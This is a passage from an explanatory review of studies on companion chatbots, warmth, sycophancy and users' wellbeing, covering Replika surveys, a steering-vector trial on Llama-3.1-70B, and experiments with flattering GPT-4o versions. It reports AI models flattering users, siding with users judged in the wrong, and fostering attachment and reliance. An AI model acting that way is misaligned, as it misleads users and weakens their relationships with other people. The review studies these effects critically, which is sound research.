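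People who join a Replika community start writing about different things. One person wrote there about losing friends and being driven "a bit crazy" by loneliness, and asked whether Replika could help. A first post like this would fall in the "after" period, although the loneliness came before Replika. Replika's maker also removed the chatbot's erotic role-play in early 2023, near the start of the period the researchers drew their users from. This distressed many people, so some of the effect may come from losing a companion rather than having one.

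Interviews with 18 users of companion chatbots suggest that the effects vary. One participant no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". Another, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, used a fictional character to practise what to say. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

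### Can motives predict problematic use?

Suh, Hadley and Saha's *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up participants in a five-week experiment that Chandra and colleagues ran in 2024. Of the 149 people who had finished the experiment, 114 answered another survey a year later. At the end of the experiment, they had rated four motives for using AI: escape, company, entertainment and practical help. Those with stronger motives of any kind scored higher on problematic use in 2025. People who had reported any wish for escape or company scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those who had reported none.

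The researchers suggest that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. In their analysis, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, and frequency of use accounted for 18%. But they measured these purposes in the same survey as problematic use, and the two measures overlap. The original problematic-use scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is a way of managing feelings.

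Calling the motives "early signals" is also premature. The researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so the people who scored high may already have had the problem in 2024, in which case their motives were a symptom of it rather than a warning. Only seven of the 114 people averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so few had a serious problem.

Over the same year, the share of participants reporting a mental health condition rose from 47% to 68%. The study had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether AI caused the increase. Neither problematic use nor frequency of use was linked to reporting a condition in 2025.

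One comparison in this study avoids the problem of direction, because the experimenters decided in 2024 who would hold daily conversations with AI. A year later, those people and the comparison group did not differ significantly in loneliness, social connection, dependence or problematic use after correction for the number of tests. However, the assigned conversations lasted only five weeks, a short exposure for a study looking for effects a year later. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the researchers could also reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 SD or more. The group assigned to talk to AI was lonelier, with a p-value of 0.024 before correction, so a larger trial with the same follow-up would be worth running.

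## Do users' ratings of a conversation predict its effect on them?

Surveys like these can't show whether the conversations people enjoy most also do them the most good, because users choose their own chatbots and topics. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, instead randomly assigned people to different versions of one chatbot. Participants rated each conversation as it ended, reported every Friday how attached they felt, and answered health questionnaires before and after the month-long study. If ratings predict a chatbot's effect on its users, the higher-rated versions should also leave people in better health.

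### One chatbot at five settings

The versions differed in relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites the user to bond with the model. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user. If the man in the new city mentioned a row with his manager, such a model might tell him it had been worried about him and describe a bad week of its own. A relationship-avoiding model would go straight to helping him word his reply.

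Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal workings instead of instructing it to be warm or formal, because users can override such instructions by asking the model to behave differently. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less personal, the models' relationship-seeking scores fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone modify. They had three language models write thousands of examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then trained a steering vector, v, a list of numbers the same length as the activations at one of the middle layers. They left the model unchanged and adjusted v until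 adding it to those activations made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other reply less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse.

During a conversation, the software replaced each activation, h, with

h + λv

where λ sets the strength and direction of the change. Suppose h were only three numbers long, (0.2, −1.1, 0.7), and v were (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). With λ at 0.5, the model would continue from (0.4, −1.0, 0.4), and with λ at −0.5 from (0.0, −1.2, 1.0). The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

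In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model warmer, more humanlike and almost as coherent as λ rose. Requests to change style shifted steered models by less than a quarter of a point, compared with about 4 points for the unsteered model (λ = 0). The main comparison therefore excludes the unsteered model and compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

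Steering the model to be warmer also raised its average score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. People who used a relationship-seeking version therefore probably received more flattery, and the trial can't separate the effects of flattery from those of warmth.

The settings are fairly close to what people use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.27. Later models may differ.

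The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or debated government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made no difference to ratings or health. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and were due to answer another survey five weeks later.

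### The first conversation and the twentieth

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Part of the narrowing was habituation, the fading of a response as an experience repeats, with ratings of the relationship-seeking versions falling by 0.17 points per session. Slightly more than half of it came from ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

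Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking. The trial supports this, but the version rated higher on the first day was still rated higher on the last, so a developer choosing between the versions by their ratings would have made the same choice on either day. If the lead had kept shrinking at a constant rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but habituation often slows down, and the trial was too short to show whether it did.

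The wording of the question mattered as much as the timing. Participants rated the two kinds of version almost equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3) that hardly changed over the month. A developer who asked users only about helpfulness would have had no reason to make the model warmer, but would have had a strong reason if they had asked how engaging it was.

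Habituation would be harder to detect in a real product. The researchers paid people to come back, so participants who had tired of the chatbot kept rating it. Ordinary users who tire of a chatbot can leave, so thumbs-up rates in conversations with Claude or ChatGPT reflect only the people who still use them, and the average could stay level while most people's enjoyment fell.

Participants also recorded their mood just before and just after talking. Relationship-seeking versions left them feeling more positive than relationship-avoiding ones, by an average of 2.9 percentage points of the scale. This benefit also faded, but the reported trends imply that more than half of it remained after a month (about 2.1 points, down from about 3.7).

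A rating at the end of a conversation also comes too early to reflect what happens when the user acts on the assistant's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. If the man in the new city gives a thumbs-up to the suggestion that he confront his manager, the company receives his rating before he has spoken to the manager.

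### How much warmth people like

People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best. The most relationship-seeking version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues described this with a dose-response curve, as a pharmacologist might for a drug:

rating = a + bλ − cλ² − dλ³

Near λ = 0, the squared and cubed terms are tiny, so more warmth raises the rating. As λ approaches 1, these terms become large enough to lower it. With invented values of 8 for b, 4 for c and 5 for d, the rating would be 2.4 points above neutral at λ = 0.5 and 1 point below neutral at λ = 1.

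Signs of attachment followed a similar curve, with sadness at the end of the week and the wish for future AI companionship both peaking at moderate settings. A company that adjusted its assistant's warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that produces the most attachment, without intending to. The typical 2025 model was already near that setting.

Kirk and colleagues used only five settings, so they can't locate the peak very precisely. They had planned a simpler comparison of the positive settings with the negative ones, but switched to curves after seeing how far the results departed from a straight line. They also report the planned comparison, which supports the main findings, but the exact shape of the curves is less certain than the fact that they bend.

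### Enjoying it less and missing it more

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually go together because people seek out what they enjoy, but a smoker may crave a cigarette and then barely enjoy it.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations were over. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher among users of relationship-seeking versions than among users of relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and it rose faster the more relationship-seeking the version was.

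Attachment that grows while novelty fades is not a bad sign in itself, since the same happens in many good marriages. The researchers argue that people in a healthy relationship also come to feel better understood, whereas users of every version felt less understood each week. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt more understood than the others, by 10 points on average, but this feeling declined faster among them. The argument is reasonable, although a month of ten-minute conversations on assigned subjects is a weak test of any relationship.

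By the end, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points out of 100 (3.2 to 8.5) more inclined to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. Discussing emotional topics had a slightly larger effect, of 7.4 points. In the separate trial, one conversation made no significant difference to this inclination a month later, so repetition seems to matter. People don't always act on their intentions, however. Most of those who answered Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up had stopped using Replika within four weeks.

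Ratings can also mislead a developer about which users want more AI companionship. Participants who began the month with worse social health, meaning more loneliness and fewer people to turn to, rated the chatbot as less engaging but expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship afterwards. Each difference was about 3 points per standard deviation of social health. This is only a correlation, but it means that a lukewarm rating from a lonely user may not be a sign that they are about to leave.

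The researchers also looked for groups that were especially sensitive to the combination of relationship-seeking AI and emotional topics, but none of their 104 tests found one. Heavy users of AI reported 11 points more separation distress than people who rarely used it, whichever version they had. The trial may still have missed a sensitive group, because detecting a difference in how groups respond takes far more people than detecting an average effect.

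### Does this amount to dependency?

The researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. The table shows the share of participants with each pattern.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.4% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 42.5%, so 29% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together.

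The classification also counts only the direction of each change, so someone whose feelings barely changed could fall into any of the four categories. The measure of wanting also had a different meaning in the fourth week. In the first three weeks, a participant who felt sad on Friday could talk to the chatbot again on Monday. In the fourth week the conversations ended for good, and the rise in sadness came mainly from that week. People often feel sad when something they enjoyed ends, even if they weren't dependent on it.

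The difference between versions is better evidence, because these problems affect both sides of the comparison and chance decided who got which version. Epidemiologists express such differences as a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without)

The published percentages and odds imply that about 26% of people with relationship-seeking versions showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with relationship-avoiding ones. That is one additional person for every 20 who use a relationship-seeking version. Another version of the paper reports one in every 23. Both estimates are imprecise. Judging from the p-value, the data are consistent with anything from about one person in 11 to one in 150.

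The number was 28 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 12 for people who had both a relationship-seeking version and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. Having both is the closest to how people use companion chatbots.

The trial shows that relationship-seeking makes people somewhat more likely to miss a chatbot they enjoy less, but not that nearly a quarter of users are becoming dependent. It measured distress at losing the chatbot more directly than a feeling of needing it. It provides even less evidence about problematic use, because the researchers fixed the number and length of the sessions, so participants couldn't talk late into the night or try to cut down and fail.

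Participants' only choice was whether to say goodbye at the end, and 44% did, compared with 28% in the single-session trial. This is consistent with repeated contact building attachment, but people signed up for one trial or the other, and those willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have been more inclined to say goodbye from the start. Many users of the most relationship-avoiding version also said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues suspect that its users were curious how it would respond, and 15.8% of them felt more negative about it afterwards.

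The wider evidence on addiction is no stronger. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to the review, people form bonds that matter to them, but the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Emotional and social health after a month

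This warmth came with no clear improvement in people's health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD in one version of the paper and −0.02 SD (−0.10 to 0.06) in another. Social health was 0.05 SD better with relationship-seeking versions, but the interval (−0.04 to 0.13) includes zero.

The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.09 SD (0.02 to 0.17). The table shows this difference alongside the difference in their ratings. Each number is the emotional-topics group's score minus the policy group's.

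| Outcome | Relationship-seeking vs relationship-avoiding | Emotional vs political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 | +2.7 |
| Engaging, month's average | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable, month's average | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful, month's average | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.4 |
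| Emotional health after a month | About 0 SD | −0.09 SD |

Ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was did not predict its effect on emotional health. In the first column, users rated the relationship-seeking versions higher, though these did them no measurable good. In the second, users' first-day ratings were higher for the emotional conversations, which left people slightly worse off. Helpfulness ratings matched the effect on emotional health in both columns, with no difference in the first and lower ratings for the emotional conversations in the second. Two comparisons are far too few to establish that helpfulness ratings can stand in for measures of emotional health, but a developer looking for a quick measurement would do better to start with helpfulness than with enjoyment.

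To test whether ratings predict effects, we should compare versions of a chatbot rather than individual users. Cheerful people probably give higher ratings to everything and also score better on health questionnaires. Ratings and health scores would then be correlated among users of a single chatbot even if it had no effect on anyone.

The chatbot may not have caused the result on emotional topics. Every weekday, people in that group had to pick a subject from a list covering health, careers and relationships, discuss it with the chatbot, and rate their satisfaction with that part of their lives before and after. Twenty such sessions might lower someone's mood whoever they talked to. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped show how much of the effect came from the chatbot.

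It is also unclear whether the emotional conversations did harm or merely failed to help, so Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long trial with the single-session one. People who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than people who did so once, by 0.16 SD (0.08 to 0.25). There was no difference for emotional topics. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may therefore have done no damage, but that people missed the benefit of talking about something else.

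This comparison is much weaker than the others because nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. Those who volunteered for daily sessions may have had more free time or steadier lives, and adjusting for their health at the start only partly corrects for these differences. A month of any regular paid activity might also do people some good.

The minus sign in the estimate for emotional topics (−0.01 SD) is probably a misprint, though it changes nothing important. The middle of the interval (−0.07 to 0.10) is above zero, and the p-value of 0.753 also fits an estimate of +0.01. The estimate for political topics, 0.16, is close to the middle of its interval.

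The gains of 0.16 and 0.01 SD differ by 0.15 SD, but the randomised comparison within the month-long trial found a gap of only 0.09 SD between the topics. The remaining 0.06 SD presumably comes from differences between the people who had a single session, which one conversation five weeks earlier is unlikely to have caused. Some of the apparent benefit of debating policy is therefore probably due to chance. These differences don't affect the randomised result that emotional topics left people slightly worse off than political ones.

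### Is a pleasant conversation enough?

These findings may not be a problem. Participants enjoyed the study (93.2% agreed that they had), and most pleasures don't improve our health a month later. We don't expect a crossword or a good lunch to lower our score on a depression questionnaire. If relationship-seeking versions put people in a better mood and did them no measurable harm, perhaps they were the better product.

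A hedonist should take this reply seriously. The null result on emotional health does little to rebut it, because a monthly questionnaire can miss small but real pleasures. Suppose a conversation lifts someone's mood by 3 points on a 100-point scale for two hours. Averaged over sixteen waking hours, the lift is about 0.4 points. If people's usual moods differ with an SD of 20 points, the benefit is about 0.02 SD, which this trial could not have detected.

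But the same versions that improved people's mood after a conversation also made them sadder when the week's conversations ended, and a hedonist has to count both. We can't tell which feeling added up to more over the month, because the researchers didn't record how long either lasted. Short surveys at random times of day would have come closer to an answer.

The reply also depends on what the conversation replaces. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, who led the research on Character.AI users, compared AI companionship to a social snack, if not junk food, because it is an appealing fix for loneliness that lacks what people need in the long run. The comparison suggests little harm to people who still spend time with others. Participants in this trial talked for 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays, which leaves plenty of time for friends, and their social health did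 not clearly change. The man in the new city talks for half an hour every evening and hasn't joined his choir. For him, a conversation that is only pleasant could be a poor use of the time, even if he would give it the same rating as they did.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and Summerfield aim to balance a user's immediate wellbeing against their long-term autonomy and their relationships with other people. On that view, pleasure has some value, and a developer needn't apologise for an assistant that people enjoy, but does need to be honest about whether it offers them anything beyond enjoyment. Someone who talks to a chatbot for fun loses nothing if fun is all it provides, but someone who talks to it every night because they believe it makes them less lonely might stop if they knew that it didn't.

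## Does an assistant that agrees with its users leave them better off?

The relationship-seeking models in Kirk and colleagues' trial were both warmer and more sycophantic, so either trait could explain their effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied the two separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute from Reddit, where other users had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions, in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. People who read an endorsement felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The style made no significant difference to either outcome.

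### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side ended up about 1 point more convinced that they were right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than people whose chatbot disapproved. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

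The agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

One point out of seven is a large effect, but it comes from comparing a chatbot that agreed with users to one that disapproved, and either could have moved people. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Blaming someone isn't quite the same as feeling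 in the right, so both results can be true, but this one makes it more likely that criticism accounts for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

These are also intentions, recorded minutes after a conversation. The closest thing to behaviour is the message that participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. But these participants had no real friendship to lose, and people in a real dispute might change their minds once they see their friend again.

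### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. In the largest, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that supported their views, another to a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking a side, and a third to a challenging version that questioned their reasoning. The fourth group had no assigned AI. Each person with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects such as relationships, careers and personal habits.

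GPT-4o tends to flatter people even without being told to, so the researchers added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes the neutral version less validating than most assistants. A developer who made an ordinary assistant slightly less flattering would probably see a smaller change than the researchers did.

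People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other versions. They were also more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, that feeling declined every week. Participants here chose personal subjects, while many of Kirk's debated government policy. This might explain the difference, but the two trials also used different models.

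The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group on outcomes beyond the conversations themselves.

| Outcome | Main outcome? | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to friends and family | Yes | 0.33 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Yes | −0.18 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | Yes | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Yes | 0.09 | 0.263 |
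| Satisfaction with social contact | No | −0.26 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | No | −0.05 | 0.719 |

By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. That gap is equivalent to about one person in five choosing an answer one point lower.

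The satisfaction result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it as an exploratory measure, and only one of their four main outcomes clearly changed. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A gap of 0.19 points can equal 0.26 SD only if the SD is about 0.7 points, which is narrow for a seven-point scale. The researchers may have used an SD that excludes stable differences between people. If so, the effect would be smaller in the units that most other trials use.

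Of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people was the closest to the suspected harm. The estimated effect was unfavourable but not statistically significant. With about 340 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 SD or more, so the result is inconclusive.

More reassuringly, three weeks of agreement about personal problems did not clearly inflate people's self-regard. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes such an effect in shorter experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which people discussed divisive political issues.

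### Why friends might seem less satisfying

Ibrahim and colleagues think people come to judge their friends against the chatbot. Their smaller studies support parts of this account. In the first, 228 people said they wanted understanding and reassurance more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one reported receiving more understanding and reassurance, but no more information.

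In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two versions and then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.27 SD). For example, if the man in the new city describes a row with his manager to an assistant that takes his side at once, answering his sister when she asks what he said to the manager may feel like hard work.

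In the three-week trial, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a mediation analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect by itself, which the researchers take as a sign that the comparison with other people matters.

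I don't find the mediation analysis convincing, because the gap partly measures how understood people feel by their friends. Suppose that people's ratings of the AI are unrelated to their social satisfaction, and that each extra point of feeling understood by friends goes with 0.37 points more satisfaction. If ratings of friends and of the AI vary by similar amounts, each point of the gap will go with about half of that, or 0.18 points. The sycophantic version narrowed the gap by 0.43 points, so the estimated effect of the comparison would be 0.43 × 0.18, or about 0.08 points. Ibrahim and colleagues report the same figure, so their result could have arisen even if nobody compared their friends with the AI.

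The researchers describe the change as one of perception, since time spent with others did not fall. A more ordinary explanation is that people who have already talked a problem through with an assistant may discuss less personal things with their friends, and find that time less satisfying as a result. The advice could also matter, because the sycophantic version's suggestions were more self-focused and less considerate of others.

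An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing all participants the same recording of someone talking over a problem with a friend. If three weeks of agreement raised people's standards, the group that used the sycophantic assistant should rate the friend as less understanding than the other participants do.

### Compared with no AI at all

People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their human interactions than people who used the neutral one. *New study*, in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes the less satisfied people as those "in the AI condition", but both groups used AI. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be compared with the others in the same way over the three weeks. The sycophantic group could have been less satisfied than the neutral group and still no worse off than people without a chatbot.

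Ibrahim and colleagues report that using AI had a "suggestive small positive effect" on general wellbeing compared with the no-AI group. They report no difference in emotional wellbeing between the sycophantic version and the other two. A developer could fairly cite these results against the claim that agreeable assistants make people miserable.

This is weak evidence that the chatbots help, though. People with a chatbot had twelve paid conversations in which to think about their own lives, while the comparison group had nothing to do between surveys. Dropout may also have affected the result, since 15.7% of people in the AI groups failed to finish all twelve conversations, while 10% of the no-AI group missed a survey. The trial of 12,365 people that Fortune reported also compared personal conversations with ordinary life, but it found lower life satisfaction among the chatbot users. I would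 give that trial more weight because it was about nine times as large.

### Which version people choose

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

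Participants chose after only three turns with each version, without knowing that one might affect how they felt about their friends. Their choice is good evidence of which version would win an A/B test, but poor evidence of what they would endorse on reflection, which is the standard in Claude's constitution. A better test would be to tell people the three-week results before asking them to choose.

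These studies also weaken the case, based on Kirk and colleagues' results, for using helpfulness ratings as a quick substitute for measuring wellbeing. People rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful, but the group that had them was less satisfied with its social life. Flattery had less effect on the answers to narrower questions. People reported getting equal amounts of practical information from the sycophantic and neutral versions, and those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. A developer could ask users whether a conversation told them anything they hadn't considered, though someone would still have to check whether the answers predict wellbeing.

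### Acting on the advice

People who act on an assistant's sound advice could benefit over the following weeks whether or not they enjoyed the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, with 2,302 adults representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while the comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Participants reported their mood and wellbeing just before and just after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

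At the follow-up, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. People reported acting on consequential suggestions about as often as on trivial ones.

Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, it scored 0.02 lower (0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Advice is therefore unlikely to have a lasting advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations over a chat about hobbies.

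Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either did better than people who talked to nobody. The trial was also too short to judge some kinds of advice. A person who decides to retrain as a nurse won't know within three weeks whether it was a good idea, and may be more anxious in the meantime.

A developer who looked only at the people who took the advice would have got a misleadingly positive result. At the follow-up, their wellbeing had improved by 0.11 more than that of people who ignored it, but the corresponding gap in the hobby group was 0.17. People who follow suggestions may be more willing to change something in their lives, or more eager to give researchers a good result.

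The comparison group was just as important for detecting harm. In every group, about 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, and without the hobby group, an observer might have blamed the advice for all of these cases. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them. About 1% of participants would otherwise have received at least one, so the results may make the advice look slightly better than it would in ordinary use.

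There was no clear overall link between how much the chatbot agreed with people and whether they followed its advice, but an exploratory analysis found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. These people may have invited the flattery. However, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the sycophantic version at random and also found that it made people more inclined to act. Flattery may therefore give an assistant more influence without improving its advice.

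### Assistants that know their users

An assistant that knows someone's circumstances could give them better advice, or it could just make them feel better understood. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot participants' personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). But people who received personalised advice did no better than people who talked about hobbies.

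In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a longer test in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it more competent and useful, but these feelings grew about as fast with the version that had no information.

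Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that memory could make people feel understood even without flattery. Five days of data are some evidence against this, as is Kirk and colleagues' finding that memory made no difference to ratings or health over a month. Memory built up over years might still make a difference.

The DeepMind researchers also report that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile. They suggest that the profile made the chatbot seem more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. This is speculative, because the profile group differed significantly from the group without personalisation only in its comfort with asking experts. The study also had no group without AI, so the decline might have come from spending five days discussing boundaries and strained relationships,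 rather than from discussing them with a chatbot.

Researchers can easily attribute an effect to the wrong cause in such a study. For example, after the first conversation, people with the memory version were less willing to take its advice than people with the unpersonalised version. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so the difference probably came from the instructions the researchers had given it.

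### When agreement is warranted

Sometimes the user is right. If someone whose partner belittles them asks whether they are overreacting, an assistant that keeps returning to the partner's point of view could persuade them to apologise to the person mistreating them. The disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment took the other side in every quarrel, though nobody had established who was at fault, so some of its users probably lost justified confidence. People also endorse each other's choices fairly often, and in the same researchers' data on everyday requests for advice, humans affirmed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases.

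An assistant's agreement is informative only if it depends on the facts. Suppose the man in the new city thinks there is a 50% chance that he was right in a row with his manager. Suppose also that his assistant sides with users 90% of the time when they are right and, as in the Reddit test, 51% of the time when they are wrong. If it agrees with him, the chance that he was right becomes

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.51) = 64%

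If the assistant disagrees, the chance that the user is right falls from 50% to 17%. An assistant that always agreed or always objected would leave the chance at 50%. Training an assistant to push back more often therefore helps only if it pushes back mainly when the user is wrong.

Advice from AI can also be good by expert standards. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' advice on wellbeing above the most popular Reddit replies for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Expert judgement may protect against flattery less than one would expect, and it doesn't show how people fared after taking the advice.

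The measured harm from agreement is small so far. People who used the sycophantic assistant were still fairly satisfied with their social lives, saw others as much as before, and felt no worse in general. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social networks were affected more. But their trial lasted three weeks, so they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

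Lower satisfaction isn't always a harm. Techno Sapiens suggests we could all do more to make the people around us feel understood, and someone who notices that their friends rarely listen may have learned something true. But an assistant that agrees with everything, never gets tired and has no problems of its own sets a standard no friend could meet. An average of 5.51 out of 7 could reflect disappointment with friends who rarely listen or disappointment that friends don't meet the assistant's standard.

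## What can conversation records show about users' wellbeing?

The trials of warm and flattering assistants each had about two thousand participants at most, too few to reveal a severe harm that affects one user in ten thousand. Developers have much more evidence in their records of what users type and how the assistant replies. There are too many conversations for staff to read, and most users wouldn't want them to, so developers can have a language model read the conversations and keep only labels, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support.

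### How a model labels a conversation

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, created 25 such labels. Each is a question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The model starts with five broad questions, about loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If it answers yes to any, it goes on to narrower ones, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, or whether the assistant uses pet names. Most conversations have little emotional content, so this order saves a lot of computing.

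The instructions tell the model to ignore any story the user wants help writing. This keeps it from counting a novelist's lonely hero as a lonely user, but could also make it miss someone who describes their own despair as fiction. Transluce, an independent tester of AI systems, found a similar weakness in assistants. It reported in August 2026 that newer ones respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly in creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Transluce used 50,000 simulated conversations, which it made more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users talk.

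Long conversations can cause false alarms. In one part of their analysis, Phang and colleagues labelled a whole conversation as emotional if any single message in it triggered the label. If the model wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly label about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. The researchers corrected for this by calculating the chance that a random selection of K messages would include a flagged one:

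score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

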